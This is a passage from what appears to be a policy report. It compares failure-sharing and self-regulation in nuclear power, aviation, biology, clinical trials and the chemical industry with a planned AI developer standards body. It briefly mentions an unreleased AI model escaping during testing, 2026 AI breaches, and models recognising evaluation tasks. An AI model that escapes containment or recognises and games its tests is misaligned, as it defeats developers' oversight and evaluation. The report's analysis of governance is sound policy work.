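Pachocki had already conceded several of these problems, including that companies are hard to compare and that the measure misses later training, and he had also asked for "other measurements". The two companies therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Larsen and his colleagues think that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other proposals, and could be part of a better scheme. That view seems right. Mowshowitz suggests starting with each company's own trend, which doesn't require a common scale, though an outsider would need to check that the company never changed the text or how it divides the text.

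### What developers can standardise now

Developers could adopt a shared norm for reporting safety tests now. The contents of a good test report are not very controversial, and a developer can list its tools, attempts and safeguards without adopting anyone else's view of which risks matter. Biological and chemical tests are the obvious place to start, because STREAM already covers them.

Methods for comparing results are partly ready. Developers could run an agreed version of each important test, with the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, alongside the version they consider best. The agreed version would allow comparison, and the other would show what the model can do when its developer tries harder. An outside evaluator should run the agreed version where possible, because two developers could follow the same instructions and still put in very different amounts of effort. Evaluators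 would also need to replace the tasks regularly and look for signs that models recognise them.

Common numerical thresholds are premature. A pass mark of 20% means nothing until developers agree on the test it applies to, and even then they would disagree about how much danger is acceptable. Perplexity offered a number before developers had a common way to measure it. If OpenAI and Anthropic want to continue working toward a common threshold, they could start by giving the same evaluator access to both sets of models and one secret text.

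## How did nuclear power and aviation get rivals to share their failures?

American nuclear utilities and airlines each began seriously sharing their failures after an accident that an earlier warning might have prevented. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer realised that the same mistake could be disastrous elsewhere, but no warning reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

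### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, as a self-regulatory body that inspects their plants and spreads lessons between them. They acted largely out of self-interest, because the public and the regulator had turned against the whole industry, including companies that ran their reactors well. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, other utilities pressed for a settlement, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper that compares nuclear power with AI. The political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews in *Hostages of Each Other* to describe how this shared vulnerability changed the industry.

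INPO sends a team to each plant, usually including people from other utilities, to watch the staff at work and compare their practices with INPO's standards. The team presents its criticisms to the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the chief executives see them at a private meeting each year, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose companies it puts at risk. Chief executives also dominate INPO's board. They held 12 of its 14 seats when INPO described its governance in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

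A bad rating can also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the utilities jointly own, requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. Finally, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant.

INPO now has about 300 staff of its own and about 60 on loan from the industry. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO also collects data on everything from single components to a plant's monthly output, and members can compare each of their reactors with the rest of the industry.

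### How INPO pressed a utility's board

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran and partly owned, and told the company's chief executive. A year later they rated the plant 5, and in late 1986 they improved the rating to 4. Zack Pate, INPO's president, repeatedly warned the company's leaders in letters and private meetings, but found them defensive.

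On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO had criticised how the company supervised its operators but apparently had not discovered that they were sleeping. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the control room more professional, told the NRC about it after managers failed to deal with the problem. Witnesses interviewed by the company alleged that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

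Philadelphia Electric mostly blamed the plant, but Pate blamed headquarters and made his case to a committee of the company's board of directors in August 1987. INPO rated the plant 5 again after an inspection in September. That month the NRC's chairman publicly rebuked the company's executives, and a spokesman called it the strongest "tongue-lashing" he had ever heard from the chairman (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987)).

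In January 1988 Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" in a 12-page letter to the committee. He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January and insisted in a note that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

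Confidential criticism achieved little for more than two years, and worked only after the NRC had closed the plant and INPO had gone over the managers' heads. By then the shutdown was also expensive, and consumer advocates were fighting the company's attempt to charge customers for replacement power (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1987). Peach Bottom is therefore good evidence for peer review backed by a regulator, but not for peer review alone.

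### The nuclear safety record

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In 1999 they ran about 86% of the time (Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI Insight* (2000)). These figures measure output better than safety, because a reactor that keeps running when it should have stopped for repairs also raises them. Automatic emergency shutdowns, a better indicator of safety, fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The United States has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

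It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused. Every utility with a reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years. Rees considered the industry's self-regulation surprisingly successful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* agrees, but argues that the self-regulation also needed the NRC's power to revoke licences and a constant threat of stricter regulation.

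The industry also had at least one very close call. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the cooling water. INPO had been inspecting the plant for about two decades.

INPO's dependence on the NRC is a weakness when the NRC does its job badly. In 1996 the watchdog group POGO complained that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that plant operators claimed to have made. The public can't easily make up for poor oversight, because it can't see INPO's findings. A consumer group sued for access to some of INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep them confidential. Utilities would probably be less frank if the reports were public, but confidentiality means that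 people living near the plants have to trust an organisation that the utilities pay for.

### Aviation's reporting system

Airlines missed a warning too. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance while approaching Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

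The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, launched a reporting programme in 1975. But it recognised that people would hesitate to confess to the agency that could punish them (AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from April 1976. The steps are set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*:

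1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or could have.
2. Two analysts, who are themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen it within five working days. They may telephone the sender for details.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without the sender's identity, to whoever can fix it.
4. NASA returns the part of the form with the sender's name on it, as proof of the report, and removes all other identifying details.
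5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

In return, the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for people who report their own violations, although it may still record that they broke a rule. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have no other violation in the previous five years, and must deliver or post the report to NASA within ten days. These exclusions stop people from using a report to escape punishment for recklessness.

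Reports averaged about 400 a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The total has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern small things. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on closed pavement so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway. NASA can't order such changes. It has also struggled with the volume of reports, and the program's director once told InvestigateWest that staff fully processed only 20% of them.

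Airlines later built their own programmes on the same principle. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees can report mistakes to a joint group from the airline, the FAA and usually their union. Air traffic controllers got a similar programme in 2008, and their share of the reports reaching NASA soon rose from about 1% to about 10%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Since 2007, a system called ASIAS has pooled such reports with data from aircraft and radar, so an airline can learn whether a problem on one of its routes also affects its competitors.

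### What happened to accident rates

A joint government and industry team that used shared data to choose safety measures estimated that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person.

Reporting deserves some of the credit, but nobody knows how much. The same decades brought better engines, better simulators, and instruments that warn crews about mountains and other aircraft. Some of these improvements drew on reports. NASA says ASRS also contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight, but it concedes that the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is "unknowable".

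The number of reports is also ambiguous. In one programme for business and charter operators, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests several explanations, including safer flying and less reporting. Even deaths are a noisy measure over short periods, because a few crashes account for most of them. In 2025 the worldwide accident rate fell while the number of deaths rose, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*.

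### Warnings that did not prevent a crash

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Aviation's reporting systems had already collected ample evidence of the danger. Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates accidents, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls there between helicopters and airplanes in less than five years. Automated data showed that helicopters and airplanes had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

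The FAA had this data but did not act on it. It mostly reviewed events one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule, so it missed the pattern. Controllers proposed moving the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, but their superiors never adopted the idea. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an investigator found that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". Counts of AI incidents create the same incentive to discourage reporting.

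The information also didn't reach people who could have used it. The army did not take part in ASIAS, and many helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator that found out changed its procedures. The NTSB now wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in such events promptly. American state laws on AI incidents don't require this kind of notification either.

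The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, exposed a different weakness, which is that pilots can't report a fault in a system they have never heard of. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and had left it out of the pilots' manual. After the first crash, some American pilots complained to ASRS about the manual, but the aircraft kept flying until after the second. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

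ASRS and ASIAS are good at collecting information about what happens during flights, but much worse at revealing what a manufacturer knows about its design. An AI developer is both the manufacturer and, during testing, the operator. A reporting system that relied on users and outside researchers would therefore miss much of the most important information.

### Which parts would work for AI developers?

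Five features did most of the work in these two industries. AI developers have some of them in part.

| Feature | Nuclear power | American aviation | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | An accident damages every utility | A crash can reduce demand for every airline | Partial; a rival's failure can also bring in customers |
| Few and known members | Every utility with a reactor | Licensed airlines, pilots and controllers | Few leading developers, but no body includes them all |
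| Trusted recipient | INPO | NASA | No equivalent |
| Protection for honest reports | Private ratings | Waived penalties, removal of names | Confidentiality under state laws, but no immunity |
| Penalties that bite | Insurance terms, pressure on boards, closure | Loss of licence, grounding | Small fines in American states, larger ones in the EU |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers also share a reputation, and that one careless company could devastate the industry. This seems right, but a shared reputation doesn't remove free riding. Suppose a disaster would cost ten developers $10 billion each, and one of them could spend $2 billion to make it five percentage points less likely. The industry's expected losses would fall by $5 billion, but that developer's own would fall by only $0.5 billion, so it wouldn't spend the money unless the other nine pressed it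 to. Their shared reputation gives them a reason to do so, but they also need to be able to see what the developer is doing and have some way to pressure it.

Companies may not organise just because they know they share a risk. From 1975 American law required nuclear utilities to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, yet they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island. The AI breaches of 2026 caused alarm but no known deaths, so they may be less like Three Mile Island than like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, which did not lead utilities to organise.

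The biggest difference from AI is competition. Nuclear utilities mostly had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a company could tell the others about a faulty valve without losing customers. Power Magazine quotes an industry saying that an accident at any plant is "an accident at every plant", and contrasts the nuclear industry with less open ones where companies fear losing an advantage. Competition came later, and INPO survived it. By 2000, 24 states had restructured their electricity markets, but even then a utility could not win the market by building a better reactor first.

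Airlines are the more encouraging example, because they share safety data even though they compete fiercely for passengers. But that data rarely helps a rival sell tickets, whereas an AI developer that describes how its unreleased model escaped may reveal how capable the model is. Developers should therefore find it easiest to share faults that reveal little about their models, such as a badly configured test environment. They were slow to share even those in 2026. Irregular took about two months after the May breaches to tell its clients about their common problem, longer than the six weeks between the United near miss and the crash that killed TWA's crew.

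Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so they could watch one another more easily than dozens of utilities could. But AI lacks the clear membership that Ostrom found in lasting agreements, and nuclear power may be losing it too. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO. The startups may reasonably think its practices suit large old reactors better than small new ones, but they would still benefit from its members' good reputation.

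Whoever receives the reports has to understand them, and those who file them have to trust that the recipient won't use them as evidence. The White House task force is a poor candidate for that trust because it has already told developers that it won't tolerate late reports. Aviation's experience suggests giving the reports to a separate technical office with no power to punish. The Frontier Model Forum could receive reports shared between companies, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Among other things, it would need its own inspectors. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates pure self-regulation the weakest of four ways of governing AI models in use, because several of the checks it considers need a trusted third party. It acknowledges that independent auditors or accredited laboratories could change this.

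Aviation's protections for reporters would need more adaptation for AI than their supporters sometimes suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited ASRS as a model of confidential reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that the AI Act follow EU aviation rules, which legally require people to report but treat them leniently and remove their names. But ASRS protects individuals, who are hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of aviation workers. There are so few AI developers that people might guess a reporter's employer, though an AI version could still protect the engineer who reports. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot who once reported his own mistake to NASA adds that confidential AI reports must also produce public lessons. ASRS publishes such lessons in its database and monthly newsletter, which makes it a better model for near-miss reports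 than INPO, whose inspection reports don't produce public lessons.

AI is furthest behind on penalties. A utility that defied INPO risked higher insurance premiums, and the NRC could close its plant. No American agency clearly has the power to shut down a frontier model, though the bills before Congress would create one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, preferably from an insurer the developers jointly own, which could inspect its members as INPO does. Existing AI insurance covers only small and medium accidents.

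That proposal deserves a trial, but its main precedent is mixed. Another insurer already covered nuclear operators against claims from the public, and this didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The paper puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion, an amount Google could pay out of its own profits. An insurer would therefore have much less power over the richest developers than over startups, unless developers that lost their insurance had to stop training or releasing models.

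## When have shared rules held or failed in science and the chemical industry?

Nuclear utilities and airlines learned to share their failures under regulators that could close or ground them. Scientists and chemical companies have often had no such regulator to enforce their shared rules. Some of these rules held, usually because a funder could withhold money or a journal could refuse to publish. Other rules changed little, even though many signed them.

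### The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what they might create. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to suspend two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as putting genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into self-replicating DNA, and the second as joining self-replicating DNA to DNA from animal viruses. No law required scientists to comply, but they seem to have done so.

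In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace most of the pause on recombinant DNA experiments with conditions for doing them. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles they adopted: scientists should consider containment when they design an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

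This was only advice until 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, made it a condition of its grants. Other federal agencies then adopted the NIH's rules, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. A scientist who ignored them could lose funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental gene treatment without his university's permission, and the NIH withdrew some of his grants.

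The NIH relaxed the rules as scientists learned more about the risks, so laboratories didn't bear the full burden for long. The rules never bound companies that took no federal money, but did influence them.

A treaty would not necessarily have worked better. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting. The convention had the authority of governments but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a member, secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme for years afterwards.

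### The Bermuda Principles on genome data

The Human Genome Project was a publicly funded effort by laboratories in several countries to read all of human DNA. Scientists normally released such data when they published a paper, and from 1992 the project's American funders allowed them six months. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda and agreed to release the data immediately, without patenting it or reserving first use for the laboratory that produced it. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* reports that a few groups feared their funders or governments would refuse.

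The main funders of the Human Genome Project settled whether participants had to release their data daily. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. Germany, Japan and France had data policies that conflicted with daily release, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, *The Bermuda Triangle*, 2018).

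Breaches were also easy to see, since anyone could check whether a laboratory's data had appeared in the public databases. The laboratories themselves benefited from the rule. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace daily release to biologists studying a nematode worm, who shared unpublished data to check its quality and coordinate their work. Later revisions clarified how outsiders could use the data and still be fair to the scientists who had produced it and hoped to publish their own analysis. In practice the principles were flexible, so daily release was partly an aspiration.

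The Bermuda Principles, which committed the Human Genome Project's laboratories to sharing their data, did not bind Celera, a company that began racing the project in 1998. Celera used the public data while restricting access to its own, a clear case of free riding. The public laboratories kept sharing because their funders wanted the data to be public whatever Celera did. Unlike cooperation in a repeated game, which depends on reciprocity, a rule can survive a rival's refusal to follow it if someone powerful wants it followed for its own sake.

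### Clinical trials: registration and results

If a company tests a drug in five trials and publishes only the one that went well, doctors will think the drug works better than it does. Registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before it starts, so that outsiders will notice if the results never appear.

Few researchers registered their trials until 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made advance registration a condition of publication in its members' journals (*Transparency in ovarian cancer clinical trial results* summarises the history). Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000. Registering a trial takes little effort, researchers badly want to publish, and an editor can check for a registration number in a minute.

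Reporting the results has gone much worse. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post a summary of the results within a year of completion. Anderson and colleagues (2015) examined 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012 and that the law probably covered. Sponsors had posted results on time for 13% of them, and for 38% by September 2013, though some had a lawful reason for delay. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found a clear improvement among 4,209 later trials, with 41% reported on time and 64% eventually. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* found results for 73 of 243 trials, or 30%, but its sample included trials the law doesn't cover. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the law doesn't cover most of the roughly 500,000 studies on the register.

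Journals have little power over a sponsor that doesn't want to publish its trial results, because such a sponsor loses nothing if an editor rejects its paper. Enforcement therefore fell to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could not fine sponsors until it adopted a further rule in 2016 (*Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*). The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in 2021.

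In Anderson's sample, drug companies reported results on time more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors did (17% against 6%). Although some companies have buried their failures, a good deal of the late or missing reporting is therefore probably neglect by people with no staff for the paperwork.

Trial registration would be worth copying for AI. A developer that announced its dangerous-capability tests before running them could not hide a bad result by claiming to have none, as firms can in Dye's model. But sponsors left more than a third of the later trials unreported even though anyone can look up which trials are overdue, so developers would also need to face consequences for reporting late.

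### The gene-edited babies

CRISPR–Cas9 is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. If a scientist uses it on an embryo that becomes a child, that child can pass the changes on to later generations. Scientists tried to repeat the Asilomar pattern by holding informal discussions, then publishing a call for a ban on certain uses, and then holding a larger conference in December 2015. The conference concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

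In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had avoided all the usual checks. He was on unpaid leave from his university, he had raised his own money, and Chinese investigators concluded that he had used a forged ethics approval. The threat of losing a grant, which had worked on Cline, therefore meant little to him. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans. Some objected to him privately, but none alerted the public, and they had no obvious authority to tell.

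He Jiankui's university fired him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The authorities also barred him for life from work in reproductive medicine. China had no specific law against what he had done, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. A specific law took effect in March 2021.

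All of this happened after the children were born. Punishment may discourage the next person, but it can't reverse the act. The same is true of releasing a dangerous model's weights.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. In American polls, favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another.

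The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the programme as ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

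Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because competition law limits the penalties that rivals may impose on one another.

### Joining for cover and relaxing once covered

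A programme like this can fail because it attracts companies with poor records, a problem economists call adverse selection. Membership makes these companies look like everyone else, and after an accident they can cite it as proof that they took care. The programme can also fail through moral hazard, where members take less care after joining because regulators, neighbours and campaigners put less pressure on them.

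Either problem leaves members polluting more than similar non-members. Suppose members' plants emit 120 tonnes of some chemical a year and similar plants outside the programme emit 100. If the members already emitted 120 before they joined, the programme attracted poor performers. If they emitted 100 before joining and 120 afterwards, they relaxed their efforts. An entry test would stop companies from joining to shield a poor record from scrutiny, but only continuing checks would stop members from relaxing their efforts.

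King and Lenox tested the two separately. Since 1987, American law has required factories to report their releases of each chemical on a long list of toxic substances, whether or not they belong to any programme. King and Lenox used these reports, up to 1996, for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business.

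Companies whose plants emitted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990, as were companies in dirtier parts of the industry. This is consistent with companies joining to shield themselves from criticism, although members may simply have reported their emissions more accurately. Larger and better-known companies were also more likely to join, presumably because they had more reputation to protect.

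King and Lenox then looked at how fast emissions fell and found no sign that membership had helped. After the programme began, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 among members. Members also improved more slowly when King and Lenox compared plants with others of their type, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies.

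Slow progress doesn't prove that members relaxed their efforts, however. A company might join because it already expects trouble cutting its pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses this problem by using the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If Dow Chemical joins because of local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant joins too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If plants like that one then pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, their owners have probably relaxed their efforts.

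In an early version of this work, a simple comparison showed members' plants polluting about 20% more per worker than similar plants. Most of that gap came from which companies had joined. After correcting for this, the difference was only 3–5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The final estimates, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and show a much larger effect from members relaxing their efforts after joining. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which cancelled out between three and four years of the industry's average progress. The exact figure deserves some caution because the two versions differ so much, but neither found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

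The best evidence for the programme is the reduction in accidents. Over the same years, membership seems to have prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year by one estimate and about 0.7 by another, so self-regulation without penalties can do some good. The programme probably did more to reduce accidents than routine emissions because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions do neither.

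Responsible Care certainly protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others in the same business. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the others' share prices by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the fall was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was almost nothing. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, and non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did. Investors' calmer reaction may have been partly justified, since accidents became less frequent and companies explained them better. But a trade association can protect its members' reputation without fixing the underlying problem, and the chemical industry's association apparently did so with pollution.

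### Outside certification

In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to its critics that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor. King later credited the industry with reacting constructively, and wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the changes seemed to be having a good effect.

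More direct tests have been disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

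An outside check can only be as demanding as the rule it tests. If a code requires a company to have a programme for reducing waste, an auditor can confirm that the programme exists and runs properly even if the company pollutes as much as before. The audits under the White House accord share this weakness. The accord also has no entry test, so it does the most to shield the signatory with the weakest controls from criticism.

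Nobody could run a study like King and Lenox's on AI developers today, because there are too few of them and no law requires both members and non-members of a shared program to publish the same kinds of figures under their own names.

### Which conditions mattered

The rules that held all had a gatekeeper that could withhold money or publication. Without one, it was not enough for breaches to be visible or for outsiders to check compliance, as the missing trial results and the certified chemical plants show. Agreement was easier when all parties gave up about the same amount, but a strong gatekeeper could partly make up for unequal sacrifices. Germany, Japan and France accepted daily release to stay in the project, although they gave up more than the other countries by doing so.

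Frontier developers don't depend on any single funder or journal. The nearest equivalents are large customers, such as governments, and the companies that supply chips and computing power. Several of those suppliers also build frontier models or invest in the developers that do, so they would have a conflict of interest as gatekeepers.

| Rule | Gatekeeper | Could outsiders see a breach? | Outside checking | Were costs similar? | Outcome |
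|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules, from 1976 | NIH and other funders | Sometimes | Funders | Fairly, among funded laboratories | Mostly held |
| Daily release of genome data, from 1996 | NIH and the Wellcome Trust | Yes | Anyone could check the databases | Mostly within the project, but not for Celera | Held within the project |
| Registration of trials, from 2005 | Medical journals | Yes | Editors | Yes, and low | Registrations rose sharply |
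| Posting of trial results, from 2007 | FDA, which rarely used its powers | Yes | Anyone could check the register | No; harder for sponsors with few staff | 41% on time and 64% eventually in the later sample |
| No pregnancies from edited embryos, from 2015 | Universities, hospitals and funders, which He avoided | No | Ethics review, which He evaded | Mostly, but He wanted to be first | Broken in 2018; prison afterwards |
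| Responsible Care, 1989–2004 | Trade association that had expelled nobody by 2000 | Emissions yes, breaches of the codes rarely | Little | No | No fall in pollution from membership; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care with certification, from 2005 | Trade association | Emissions yes, breaches of the codes rarely | Auditors of management systems | No | No measurable further gain |

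## Would a standards body run by the developers work?

Frontier developers have no funder or journal that can make them follow a shared rule, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body. It could settle some of the technical disagreements that make their safety tests hard to compare. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but the body they are now planning reportedly has none. It is unclear what such a body could do about a developer that ignored its standards.

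### From a federal watchdog to a private one

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026 that the United States create a federally supervised body to test the most powerful models. Developers would pay most of the cost, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. A model that passed certain thresholds on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier model, and its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release.

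Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger seemed serious enough.

The government was already considering something similar. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. Developers wanted more predictable treatment. In June, Anthropic had temporarily disabled two models because of American export controls, and OpenAI had changed another model at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

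Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

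Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name and says it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had preferred federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The reports don't specify enforcement powers or any members beyond the three founders.

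Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, whose signatories promised to meet regularly to update safety standards. Those meetings could bring the Authority more members or make it redundant.

Without federal backing, the Authority could carry out only the first half of Hassabis's plan. Three companies can agree to submit their own models for review, but they cannot keep a fourth company's model off the American market.

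### How FINRA polices brokers

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and by law nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join and follow its rules. FINRA writes those rules, which generally need the SEC's approval. It also inspects members and can fine, suspend or expel them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

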